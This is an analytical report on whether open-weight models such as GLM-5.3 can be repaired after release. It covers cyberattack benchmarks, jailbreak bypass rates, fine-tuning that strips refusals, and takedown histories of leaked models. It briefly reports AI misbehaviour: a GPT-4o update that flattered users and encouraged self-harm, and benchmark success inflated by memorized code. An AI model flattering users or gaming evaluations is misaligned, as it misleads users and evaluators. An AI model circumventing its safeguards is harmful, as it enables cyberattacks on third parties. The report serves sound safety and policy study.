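# Can a capable AI model released without safeguards be made safe afterwards?

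## What is released when a model's weights get out

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download and run. Developers publish such models on purpose, but someone can also steal a model or post it by mistake. Either way, strangers end up with copies that the developer cannot reach. The developer cannot send those copies a security fix, as a phone maker can for the phones it has sold, so if the model turns out to be good at something dangerous, any remedy has to work some other way. The problem became pressing in 2026, when the best open-weight models began to complete multi-stage cyberattacks in tests while trailing the best closed models by months rather than years.

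Someone who downloads a model gets mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text, or token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are set by training, in which the developer's computers score the model's output, adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have scored better, and repeat this many times over. Everything the model can do is stored in the weights, and so is how it tends to behave. The file has no separate section for knowledge of chemistry or for caution. It doesn't check a licence or contact the developer, and it does nothing until someone loads it.

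This report uses GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), as a running example. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, which accompanies the download, lists 753 billion weights. The model is far too big to run on a laptop, but a company or a criminal group could run it on a few rented servers.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of data. It costs far less than building a model from nothing because it starts from weights that already work. GLM-5.3 is a product of fine-tuning. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Z.ai took its previous model, GLM-5.2, and trained it on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces without changing the architecture. In each workspace, the model attempted a long task, such as finding out why a piece of software had slowed down, and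 a separate program graded the attempt. Most fine-tuning is smaller in scale than this, such as a firm adapting a model to its own documents. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model for whatever purpose they choose.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers. The user types into a website or an app, or connects a program through an API (an interface for software), and the provider sends back an answer. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Users can download an open-weight model and run it without any provider. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did not need the cooperation of the developer, Z.ai, to test GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They never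 sent a query to Z.ai, so the company had no requests to screen or account to suspend.

A model can be both hosted and open. Z.ai sells access to GLM-5.3 by subscription and through an API, and it also gives the weights away. Whether GLM-5.3 is safeguarded therefore depends on whether someone uses it through Z.ai's service or from the released weights.

### Safeguards in the file and safeguards around it

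CAISI distinguishes "model-level" safeguards, which are in the weights and go wherever the weights go, from "system-level" safeguards, which are separate tools or staff that stay with the provider. The options for repairing a model after release depend largely on this difference.

The most common model-level safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests that it could carry out. In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, refusals depended more on how a request was worded than on the work it involved. The model refused most of the time on 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to talk a model out of refusing). CAISI then gave it ten tasks that consisted of building a working attack on a known software flaw, step by step, without malicious wording, and it refused none of them.

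A model may also be harmless in some respect because it lacks the ability to do harm. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, is an example. The Batch reports that American and British government testers gave it 41 tasks in attacking a web browser's code, and that it never achieved the most severe outcome, making the target run any program the attacker chooses. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. No one has said that Kimi K3's weakness was designed as a safeguard, but it protects people in the same way, and every copy of the weights has it.

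Further training can remove a refusal more easily than it can add a missing ability. A model that refuses still has the ability, and *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), an article from Newsroom America, notes that researchers have shown it is surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply. Adding a missing ability is still possible. Z.ai more than doubled its model's score at building attacks by fine-tuning alone.

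System-level safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns over many requests, identity checks, and account bans. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, screens queries for hacking and biological weapons risks and can close an account. These safeguards can be quite strong because the provider can update them quickly and the user cannot change them, but none of them is included when someone downloads the model's weights. For this reason, CAISI warned that tests run through Z.ai's own API might give different results from CAISI's tests of the downloaded weights, especially on safeguards.

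### Who can still change what

If a company launches a capable model as a hosted service without filters, the company can still fix the problem because only it has the weights. It can add filters the next morning, retrain the model, restrict access to verified customers or switch the model off. Every user gets the change at once because they all depend on the same servers. But the company cannot take back what the model has already produced, such as attack code that a customer generated on the first night.

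If a few people steal the weights, the developer keeps full control of its own service, and its repairs there protect the public from ordinary misuse of that service. The stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thieves alter it. The developer can hope that the number of copies stays small. Thieves may keep the file to themselves because a secret capability is worth more than a shared one, and police or courts can in principle seize a handful of machines. That hope is weak if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. The developer may also not know about the theft, in which case nobody is trying to stop the copies from spreading.

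Weights may also be posted on a public site and deleted within hours. Fast deletion can work, because the files are so large that downloading them takes time. At one byte per weight, a common compact format, a model like GLM-5.3 takes up about 750 gigabytes. Downloading that takes a little under two hours at one gigabit per second, and most of a day on a household connection a tenth as fast. The site's logs may show whether anyone finished. But if even one person with a complete copy is willing to share it, the weights can start spreading again, and no one can rule out that such a copy exists.

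The widely mirrored open release is the hardest of the four. By early September 2026, soon after GLM-5.3's weights came out, its Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in the past month. That figure counts downloads, not people, and automated systems can inflate it, so there are surely fewer separate holders, but still far too many to trace. The same page listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which are compressed copies that store each weight less precisely and so run on cheaper hardware. The developer can still edit its own page, filter its own service and build the next model differently, and a sharing site can take down a modified version posted there. But neither the developer nor the site can change the copies other people have already downloaded, which those people can modify as they please.

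A model can move from the first of these situations to the last, but not back. GLM-5.3 went from the first to the last in about two weeks, on a schedule that Z.ai had announced beforehand.

### GLM-5.3, August to October 2026

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on the safeguards. A select group of launch partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, under a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Early access seems to have extended beyond launch partners, since The Batch listed ordinary subscriptions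 from $18 a month and a paid API before the weights came out. Until it released the weights, Z.ai could still have changed anything about the model for everyone. It released them at the end of August. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September.

The reason for the delay was that the model had become good at attacking software. Z.ai had trained it to find flaws. It writes in the model card that cyber ability grew faster than it expected, with the largest gains in exploitation, the business of turning a flaw into a working attack. The card gives scores on three tests, all run by Z.ai on its own model:

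| Test | What the score counts | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Share of 1,507 tasks in which the model finds a flaw and confirms it by triggering an error; one try, no time limit | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym | Attack-building tasks completed out of 869, within 2 hours / 6 hours | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |
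| ExploitBench | Average progress toward full control of the target, over 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

Z.ai's card labels the Anthropic column "Claude Fable 5". Baptista and Chen attribute the same figures to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations.

GLM-5.3 had matched the best American models at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them. In six hours it completed 15% of the ExploitGym tasks, against 28% for Anthropic's model. The scores also depend somewhat on how Z.ai measured them. For ExploitGym, Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens a second, so someone running it on slower hardware would get less done in the same time. For ExploitBench, Z.ai pooled the model's results across three revisions of each task, which can only raise a score.

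Z.ai's reported scores for its own models seem mostly credible. CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 and got 21.4%, not far below Z.ai's 24.4%. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That finding fits the jump Z.ai reported.

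Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran a test closer to a real intrusion. It gave the officially released weights of GLM-5.3 13 scenarios based on actual incidents, in which the model had to choose a way in, move between machines on a simulated network and recover when an approach failed. The model completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Counting a single success is a generous standard, but it may be the relevant one for an attacker who can retry for the cost of electricity. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment that was not identical, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

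Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores. When it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what has changed. Cutting off the internet, as Z.ai largely did in its tests, does not prevent this. Closed models also draw on memorized code, so the models' ranking may be more reliable than their absolute scores. Flaws in unfamiliar private code could be much harder for all of them to find.

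In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne, a smaller gap than Z.ai's test found. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the tests differ and Anthropic has issued more than one version of Mythos. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about open models, so a second opinion is useful. CAISI, which sells no model, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. The research group Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

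### Was it released "without safeguards"?

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Z.ai says that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

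These statements are less opposed than they look, because Z.ai's list mixes the two kinds of safeguard. Screening and monitoring are programs that run beside a model on a server and are not in its weights. They may protect Z.ai's hosted service well, but outsiders can't tell from the weights. The model card mentions no filter or monitor to go with the download, and if Z.ai had supplied one, the downloader would decide whether to turn it on. The "trusted access" programme likewise controls access to a service. Judging from how such systems work, the refusal training is very probably the only one of the three protections that a downloader receives.

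The refusal training seems to do little to stop the model from helping with attacks on software. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and Irregular used the released weights exactly as Z.ai had published them. The public version can carry an attack across several machines, so Z.ai did not reserve the dangerous skills for verified users.

By "safeguarded" Claude, Anthropic presumably means Claude with Anthropic's filters running around it. If so, its comparison is partly between a model file on its own and a full service, and any open-weight model would compare poorly. "No meaningful safeguards" is a fair description of the downloaded GLM-5.3 for cyberattacks, but not of everything Z.ai built. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights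 were public.

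## What "made safe" can mean once copies exist

Suppose Z.ai published a corrected GLM-5.3 tomorrow, with refusal training that held up in every test. People who then called the model safe could mean three different things. The weakest claim is that a repaired version exists, meaning new weights or a new hosted service with a safeguard that works. A stronger claim is that most use is now safe, because most people who run the model run it with the safeguard. The strongest is that no capable attacker can use the model for serious harm. A capable attacker is someone with the skill, hardware and patience to look for a way around the safeguard.

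A developer can establish in its own lab that a repaired version exists. Whether most use is safe depends on which version other people run, and the developer has no figures on that when they self-host (run the model on hardware they own or rent). The claim about capable attackers concerns the worst case, so averages are little help. Nearly all use of a model is harmless to begin with, and even if 95% of users had updated, most of the people planning an attack could be in the other 5%.

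The answers differ across the four kinds of release:

| Release situation | A repaired version exists | Most use is safe | No capable attacker can use it for serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service launched without filters | Yes, once the company adds them | Yes, since everyone depends on the same servers | Only if the new safeguards withstand determined users |
| Weights stolen by a few people | Yes, on the developer's service | Yes | No, unless the thieves lose every copy or cannot run it |
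| Weights posted, then deleted within hours | Yes, on the developer's service | Very probably | Depends on whether anyone finished the download |
| Widely mirrored open release | Yes, if someone makes one | Possibly, if hosts and downloaders adopt it | No, if the argument below holds |

A repair can plausibly achieve all three only when the model is hosted. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI did not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hosted repairs can still leave gaps, though the provider can keep patching them. The Next Web's *Open-weight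 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

If the model's weights are stolen, it hardly matters that most use is safe, because the few people with the stolen file are the ones worth worrying about. This case is still mostly hypothetical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no thefts of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025.

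In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe how a developer can respond when a model proves dangerous after launch. It can block particular users, limit how many requests each can make, filter outputs, remove capabilities, or shut the model down. They caution in the abstract that these measures assume control over access, and that for open models such restrictions are "largely unenforceable". In one of their hypothetical scenarios, the weights of a company's most powerful model leak, and people use the leaked model to devise attacks on a rival company's hosted model. The rival withdraws its own model, trains its defences against a copy of the leaked one, and later restores service, but nobody tries to repair the leaked model.

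### The argument that repair fails

The case against repair after release has five premises:

1. Nobody can recall the copies that other people already hold.
2. A repair produces a new version and leaves the original copies as they were.
3. An attacker chooses which copy to use.
4. An attacker who has only the repaired weights can remove the safeguard, at some cost.
5. Safeguards on a hosted service bind only the people who use that service.

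If all five are true, a repair cannot stop a capable attacker. Where original copies are easy to find, the attacker can use one, however good the repaired version is. When originals are scarce, the difficulty of removing safeguards and the share of use that hosted safeguards cover become important.

In November 2026, Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that nobody can close an open-weight model retroactively, and that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. If a developer comes to judge a model unacceptably dangerous after publishing it, the framework offers no repair, only "ecosystem-level responses", meaning action by hosts, sharing sites and defenders.

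The premise about recall depends most on how the model got out. It is secure for GLM-5.3 but weaker for a stolen or briefly posted model, of which only a few copies may exist. Incomplete takedowns can also help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the main sharing sites significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get copies elsewhere. Download logs from the hours before a deletion, along with records of how soon a withdrawn model reappears and how hard it is to find, would settle how much takedowns help.

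Repairing a released model does not change the original copies people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people will go on misusing existing image generators to make sexual pictures of others without consent, even if future models have robust safeguards. One could dispute whether the original copies stay dangerous, since models go out of date. Ordinary users move to better ones, and defenders fix the flaws that an old model can find. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead of closed models at about six months and treats it as time to warn people and prepare. But that argument is about AI systems seizing power, and the same essay calls misuse by humans more troubling.

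A released model probably does become less dangerous for cybersecurity as it ages, but unevenly, because many organisations run software that nobody has patched for years. In biology the risk would fall much more slowly, because people's immune systems can't be updated as often as software. Researchers could settle the question for hacking fairly simply by running the original GLM-5.3 every few months against both fully patched systems and systems as organisations really maintain them, and measuring how fast its success rate falls.

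Many would-be attackers will use whichever version comes up first in a search or is already in an app, rather than compare versions and pick the worst. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run models as they find them and copy published jailbreaks; skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single server; professional teams, who can retrain a model fully and build tools around it; and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. Most people are in the first group and could not do what the other groups can.

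People who lack the skill to strip a model's safeguards don't need it, because one professional team can strip them and post the result for everyone else to download. This seems to be happening already. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. So the skill objection holds only for a model that no skilled person has modified and reposted, and a leading model is unlikely to stay in that position. Investigators of real incidents could show how far the objection holds if they recorded which version of which model the attacker ran and where it came from.

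Experts mostly agree that safeguards can be stripped from repaired weights. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the process laborious. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI tampered with all 21 leading open-weight models it tested. Experts disagree about whether the added difficulty matters, and there is a good argument that it does, because small obstacles deter many people. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a safeguard, and someone acting on a bad impulse may give up after the first refusal.

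Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this into a mathematical model of release decisions. If opportunistic users would cause misuse *m* with an unrestricted model, a default safeguard that deters a share *δ* of that misuse leaves (1 − *δ*)*m*. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguard, so it does not hinder them, and that it slightly hinders legitimate defenders through unnecessary refusals. On these assumptions, a removable safeguard is worth having whenever *δ* is large and the nuisance to defenders is small. Commey does not claim to know *δ*, and advises anyone reviewing a release to measure deterrence and nuisance separately.

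When such a safeguard is added after release, however, an attacker who finds it too hard to remove can look for an original copy instead, which limits how much protection it can add. A developer might spend a year making removal ten times as expensive and gain almost nothing if the original is still easy to download. The relevant evidence is therefore how the money and expertise needed to remove the safeguard compare with the effort of finding an original.

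One objection to the last premise, that hosted safeguards bind only hosted users, is that few people can run a model the size of GLM-5.3 at home. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because these models require serious computing power and expertise. Everyone else has to go through a provider, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that dedicated hosts know which models they are serving, so a developer could arrange monitoring with them. But a person can also rent bare servers, as CAISI did, or run a compressed copy on cheaper hardware. Abuse reports from hosts and cloud companies could show how many attackers do this rather than use whichever host checks its users least.

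Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in at the company in July 2026, it first used leading models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the investigators then switched to their own copy of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened. They noted that the attacker, whom they had not yet identified, was not bound by any usage policy.

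### How much misuse a repair leaves

A little arithmetic shows how these objections interact. Count only the misuse attempts that would have succeeded before the repair. Let *q* be the share that use original copies, and let *r* be the probability that the repair fails to stop an attempt that does run into it. The original copies let through everything in *q*. The remaining share, 1 − *q*, meets the repair, which lets through a fraction *r* of it. The share of misuse that remains is

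*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

Suppose there are 100 attempts, with *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.2. These numbers are invented and are not estimates for GLM-5.3 or any other model. Thirty attempts use original copies and succeed. The repair applies to the other 70 and fails in 14 of them. In total, 44 attempts succeed, so 0.44 of the original misuse remains. If the repair were perfect (*r* = 0), 0.3 would still remain.

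Improving the safeguard can never reduce the remaining misuse below *q*. With the same invented numbers, a takedown campaign that cut *q* from 0.3 to 0.1 without improving the mediocre safeguard would reduce the remaining misuse to 0.28, slightly below the 0.3 that a perfect safeguard alone would leave. For a purely hosted model, *q* is zero and only *r* matters, which is why fixing a hosted model reduces misuse so much more.

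The formula overstates the repair's benefit in one respect, because it holds *q* fixed. In the first example, the repair blocks 56 attempts. If half of those people find an original copy, another 28 attempts succeed and the total rises from 44 to 72. A better safeguard leads more people to look for an original copy. How many do so depends on how much a small obstacle deters people, which, as before, is unknown.

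It also gives every attempt equal weight. Most attempts at misuse are presumably clumsy and would do limited damage, while a few skilled groups could cause most of the serious harm, and those groups are the most likely to use originals. A repair could therefore stop 56% of attempts but prevent a much smaller share of the harm. It would be real progress toward making most use safe but would do very little to stop capable attackers.

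### Marginal risk

Besides comparing a model before and after its repair, we can assess its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by other models, search engines and older tools. For example, Kapoor and colleagues note that much of the accurate information a model might give about dangerous pathogens is already on the public internet.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk open models add to what already exists. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. Then the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. The paper checks seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and finds six incomplete. It also makes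 preliminary judgements of its own about two threats. It rates the marginal risk as considerable for non-consensual sexual images, because a tailored model lets a novice do what once took some skill with Photoshop, and as low for automated discovery of software flaws.

That second verdict dates from February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated such work with open models. They said it rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Open-weight models can now complete attacks across several machines in tests, so the verdict needs to be reassessed.

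Developers use the idea in release decisions. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave extra weight to the comparison with existing models when it assessed gpt-oss, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the open models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The small gap with the closed model looks worrying, but the similar scores of the other open models suggest that the release changed rather little.

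Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) uses similar reasoning to conclude that the company's model Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. Inkling was no more capable than its rivals, but the company did not think that was enough, so it also considered whether features such as easy customisation made existing dangers more accessible.

The availability of similar public models affects how much a repair helps, as well as how much harm a release does. If Z.ai somehow replaced every copy of GLM-5.3 with a perfectly safeguarded one, but five equally capable models without safeguards were available, attackers would switch to one of those, and the number of successful attacks might hardly change. The strongest claim would then be true of GLM-5.3, but it would do little to protect a hospital's computers.

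GLM-5.3 was not in that position when it came out. CAISI ranked it above every other downloadable model for cyber tasks, and it was far better than its predecessor at building attacks, so it added a good deal to what downloadable models could do. It added less raw ability compared with the best closed models, but a closed model is a substitute for an attacker only if its safeguards let the attack through. Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline, so analysts should state which one they use.

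The answer also depends on who wants to use the model. Commey supposes that an actor without access to a model finds an adequate substitute at an average rate of *λ* per year. The chance of still having none after *t* years is then *e*^(−*λt*), which is also the fraction of the model's usefulness that release adds for the actor at that date. For the baseline, Commey assumes rather than measures *λ*, using 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for the scattered population of defenders. At these rates, release adds about 39% of the model's usefulness for the adversaries after one year and 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no alternatives, gain nearly all of it.

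A safeguard added after release can still do some good even if users can remove it, because it is most likely to stop opportunists, who gained the most from the release. It barely hinders a foreign intelligence service that would have had something equivalent within a year, but that service also gained comparatively little from the release. The safeguard won't stop opportunists if someone else removes it for them, or if an original copy is just as easy to download.

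Marginal risk can be misleading when developers assess it one release at a time. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than those already public, so it looks acceptable and then becomes the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raised some risk by 5% (another invented figure), that risk would end up 63% higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog in slowly heating water, and recommends that companies or regulators first set a limit on total risk and measure each addition against it. It adds that danger need not rise with capability if defences improve quickly enough.

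## Withdrawing copies and replacing them

The argument against repair starts from the premise that nobody can recall downloaded copies, which is true almost by definition. But it takes evidence to tell whether the people who hold those copies will upload them again, how soon, and whether anyone else will still want them by then. Three well-known cases since 2023 give some idea.

### Two leaks

Meta offered LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent has no central server to switch off. Everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so it stays available as long as a few of those people leave their computers on. At two bytes per weight, the four sizes total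 about 236 gigabytes. The smallest is 14 gigabytes, which an ordinary household connection could download in about 20 minutes.

Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and Meta sent takedown requests. In a notice of 20 March, which is in GitHub's public record, a firm acting for Meta (2023) complained about a single repository that helped people download the weights. It added that most of the repository's forks (copies that GitHub keeps linked to the parent) infringed Meta's rights in the same way. By the next day GitHub had applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. A host can evidently take down hundreds of copies at once if it knows which were copied from which. But the notice went out more than two weeks after the leak and could not affect the torrent. In a June letter quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh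 Hawley, 2023), two US senators described the model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

Meta's licence did influence people who wanted to comply with it. The academic team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its own weights and Meta's, which were useless without the original weights. Then in July Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the old one.

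The French company Mistral hardly tried to withdraw a language model that leaked in late January 2024. An anonymous user posted it on Hugging Face under the name "Miqu", and people who tested it noticed that it answered much like Mistral's paid models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model in compressed form, with a watermark. By then users had converted the compressed files into a format suitable for fine-tuning and had begun to build variants. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might consider attribution, but he didn't demand that the page come down, and copies stayed on the site. A watermark can discourage further leaks by helping a company identify which customer leaked a model, but it has no effect on copies already made.

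Neither leak shows how well a determined effort in the first hours would work, because nobody made one. Meta was slow to respond, and Mistral was relaxed about its leak. Both models were also modest by today's standards, and neither company was trying to keep a dangerous ability from the public.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

In the third case, people did want the model gone because of the harm it was doing. The New York company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns written descriptions into pictures, in October 2022. The London company Stability AI had paid for the computing power. Fourteen months later, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported finding many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that supplied some of the training data for the Stable Diffusion series.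 Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, also called version 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

He wanted reputable sites to stop offering versions of it for download, particularly ones with no safeguards against abusive images. PBS described the aim as pushing the model into the darkest corners of the internet. Nobody seems to have thought that private copies could be withdrawn. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said in an article carried by Fortune (2023), since many people already had the model on their own machines.

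Runway deleted its Hugging Face page on 29 August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), two AI safety experts who had been pressing the hosts with questions took some credit for the deletion. They reported that the page had drawn more than 6 million downloads in the previous month, and that Hugging Face denied having removed Stable Diffusion 1.5. Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI images, kept the model and hundreds of its derivatives, and a spokesperson said it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse.

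The gap on Hugging Face did not last either. When a user called aki0327 asked on the site's forum why the download no longer worked, someone replied that another repository there had the same content. Copies like that one became popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's internal download records, counting each user at most once a day for each model. Among models created on the site between August 2024 and August 2025, one named after Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, with 2.4% of downloads, and another came fifth, with 1.1%. Runway's own page dated from 2022, so these were almost certainly re-uploads. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which came first with 2.8%.

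That comparison probably overstates how much people still used 1.5. Longpre and colleagues explain that a lot of old software keeps downloading models automatically when nobody is really using them, so they ignore downloads of models more than a year old in much of their analysis. But a re-upload gets a new creation date, so an old program pointed at the new address would look like new demand. Still, someone had to change the address, and evidently a great many people did.

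### Did a safer successor displace it?

A safer successor did not displace Stable Diffusion 1.5. In November 2022, a month after 1.5 came out, Stability AI released version 2, trained on images with most of the explicit material filtered out. In August 2024, 21 months later, 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face.

The filter was one reason. Many users complained about it, and Stability AI loosened it within weeks, in version 2.1. But version 2 also used a different component to interpret prompts, so prompts that people had spent weeks refining stopped working, and add-ons made for 1.5 didn't fit it. Even users unaffected by the filter had good reason to stay with 1.5. We therefore can't tell from this case how many users a successor would lose if the filter were the only difference.

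Stable Diffusion XL, a later and much better model, did find a large audience. It ranks fifth in Longpre and colleagues' all-time list, which counts each model's downloads during its first year, while version 2 is not in the top ten. Stability AI says it filtered the training data for its later models too, so filtering alone does not seem to deter people if the pictures are good enough. But XL had been out for over a year when version 1.5 was getting those 6 million monthly downloads, so it had added users without taking away the old model's.

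The users who most needed to switch to a safer version were the least likely to do so. The child-safety organisation Thorn, in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), found that models based on 1.5 were still the most popular tool in offender communities in November 2024, two years after version 2 came out and three months after Runway's deletion. This is unsurprising, since an offender gains nothing from a version that is worse at producing what he wants. A safer successor may therefore lower the share of all use that relies on original copies while barely changing *q*, the previous section's term for that share among people attempting misuse.

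The same would presumably happen with GLM-5.3. If Z.ai released a version that differed only in having stronger refusals, most people who already had the model would have no reason to download such a large file again. If it released a model that was better at programming and also refused to build attacks, many ordinary users would switch within months, as they do for any better model, but attackers could keep the old one.

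Replacing the file at its usual address might do more than either deleting it or publishing the successor elsewhere. Much software fetches a model by the name of its page and takes whatever version is there now, unless the programmer has specified one. When Runway deleted its page, those programs broke, and their owners went looking for another copy. If Runway had put a compatible model with better safeguards there instead, many of the programs would have switched without their owners noticing. Some owners would reasonably object to a silent change in a tool they depend on. A replacement would also not reach people who already had the file or who get it from somebody else.

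Many people get models from someone other than the original developer. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other developers' models. One such community group accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own pages. A developer that wanted to withdraw or replace a model would need all of these intermediaries to cooperate, or the host to act on its behalf.

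### What platforms take down now

Hugging Face is the most important host, and it does remove models, but its criteria are unclear. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the newsletter Transformer counted more than 6,500 models there in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. In November the same uploader still had another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards on the site, which users could download after accepting conditions, and other models advertised as unrestricted. Models from other uploaders that were openly described as built for attacks also remained. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

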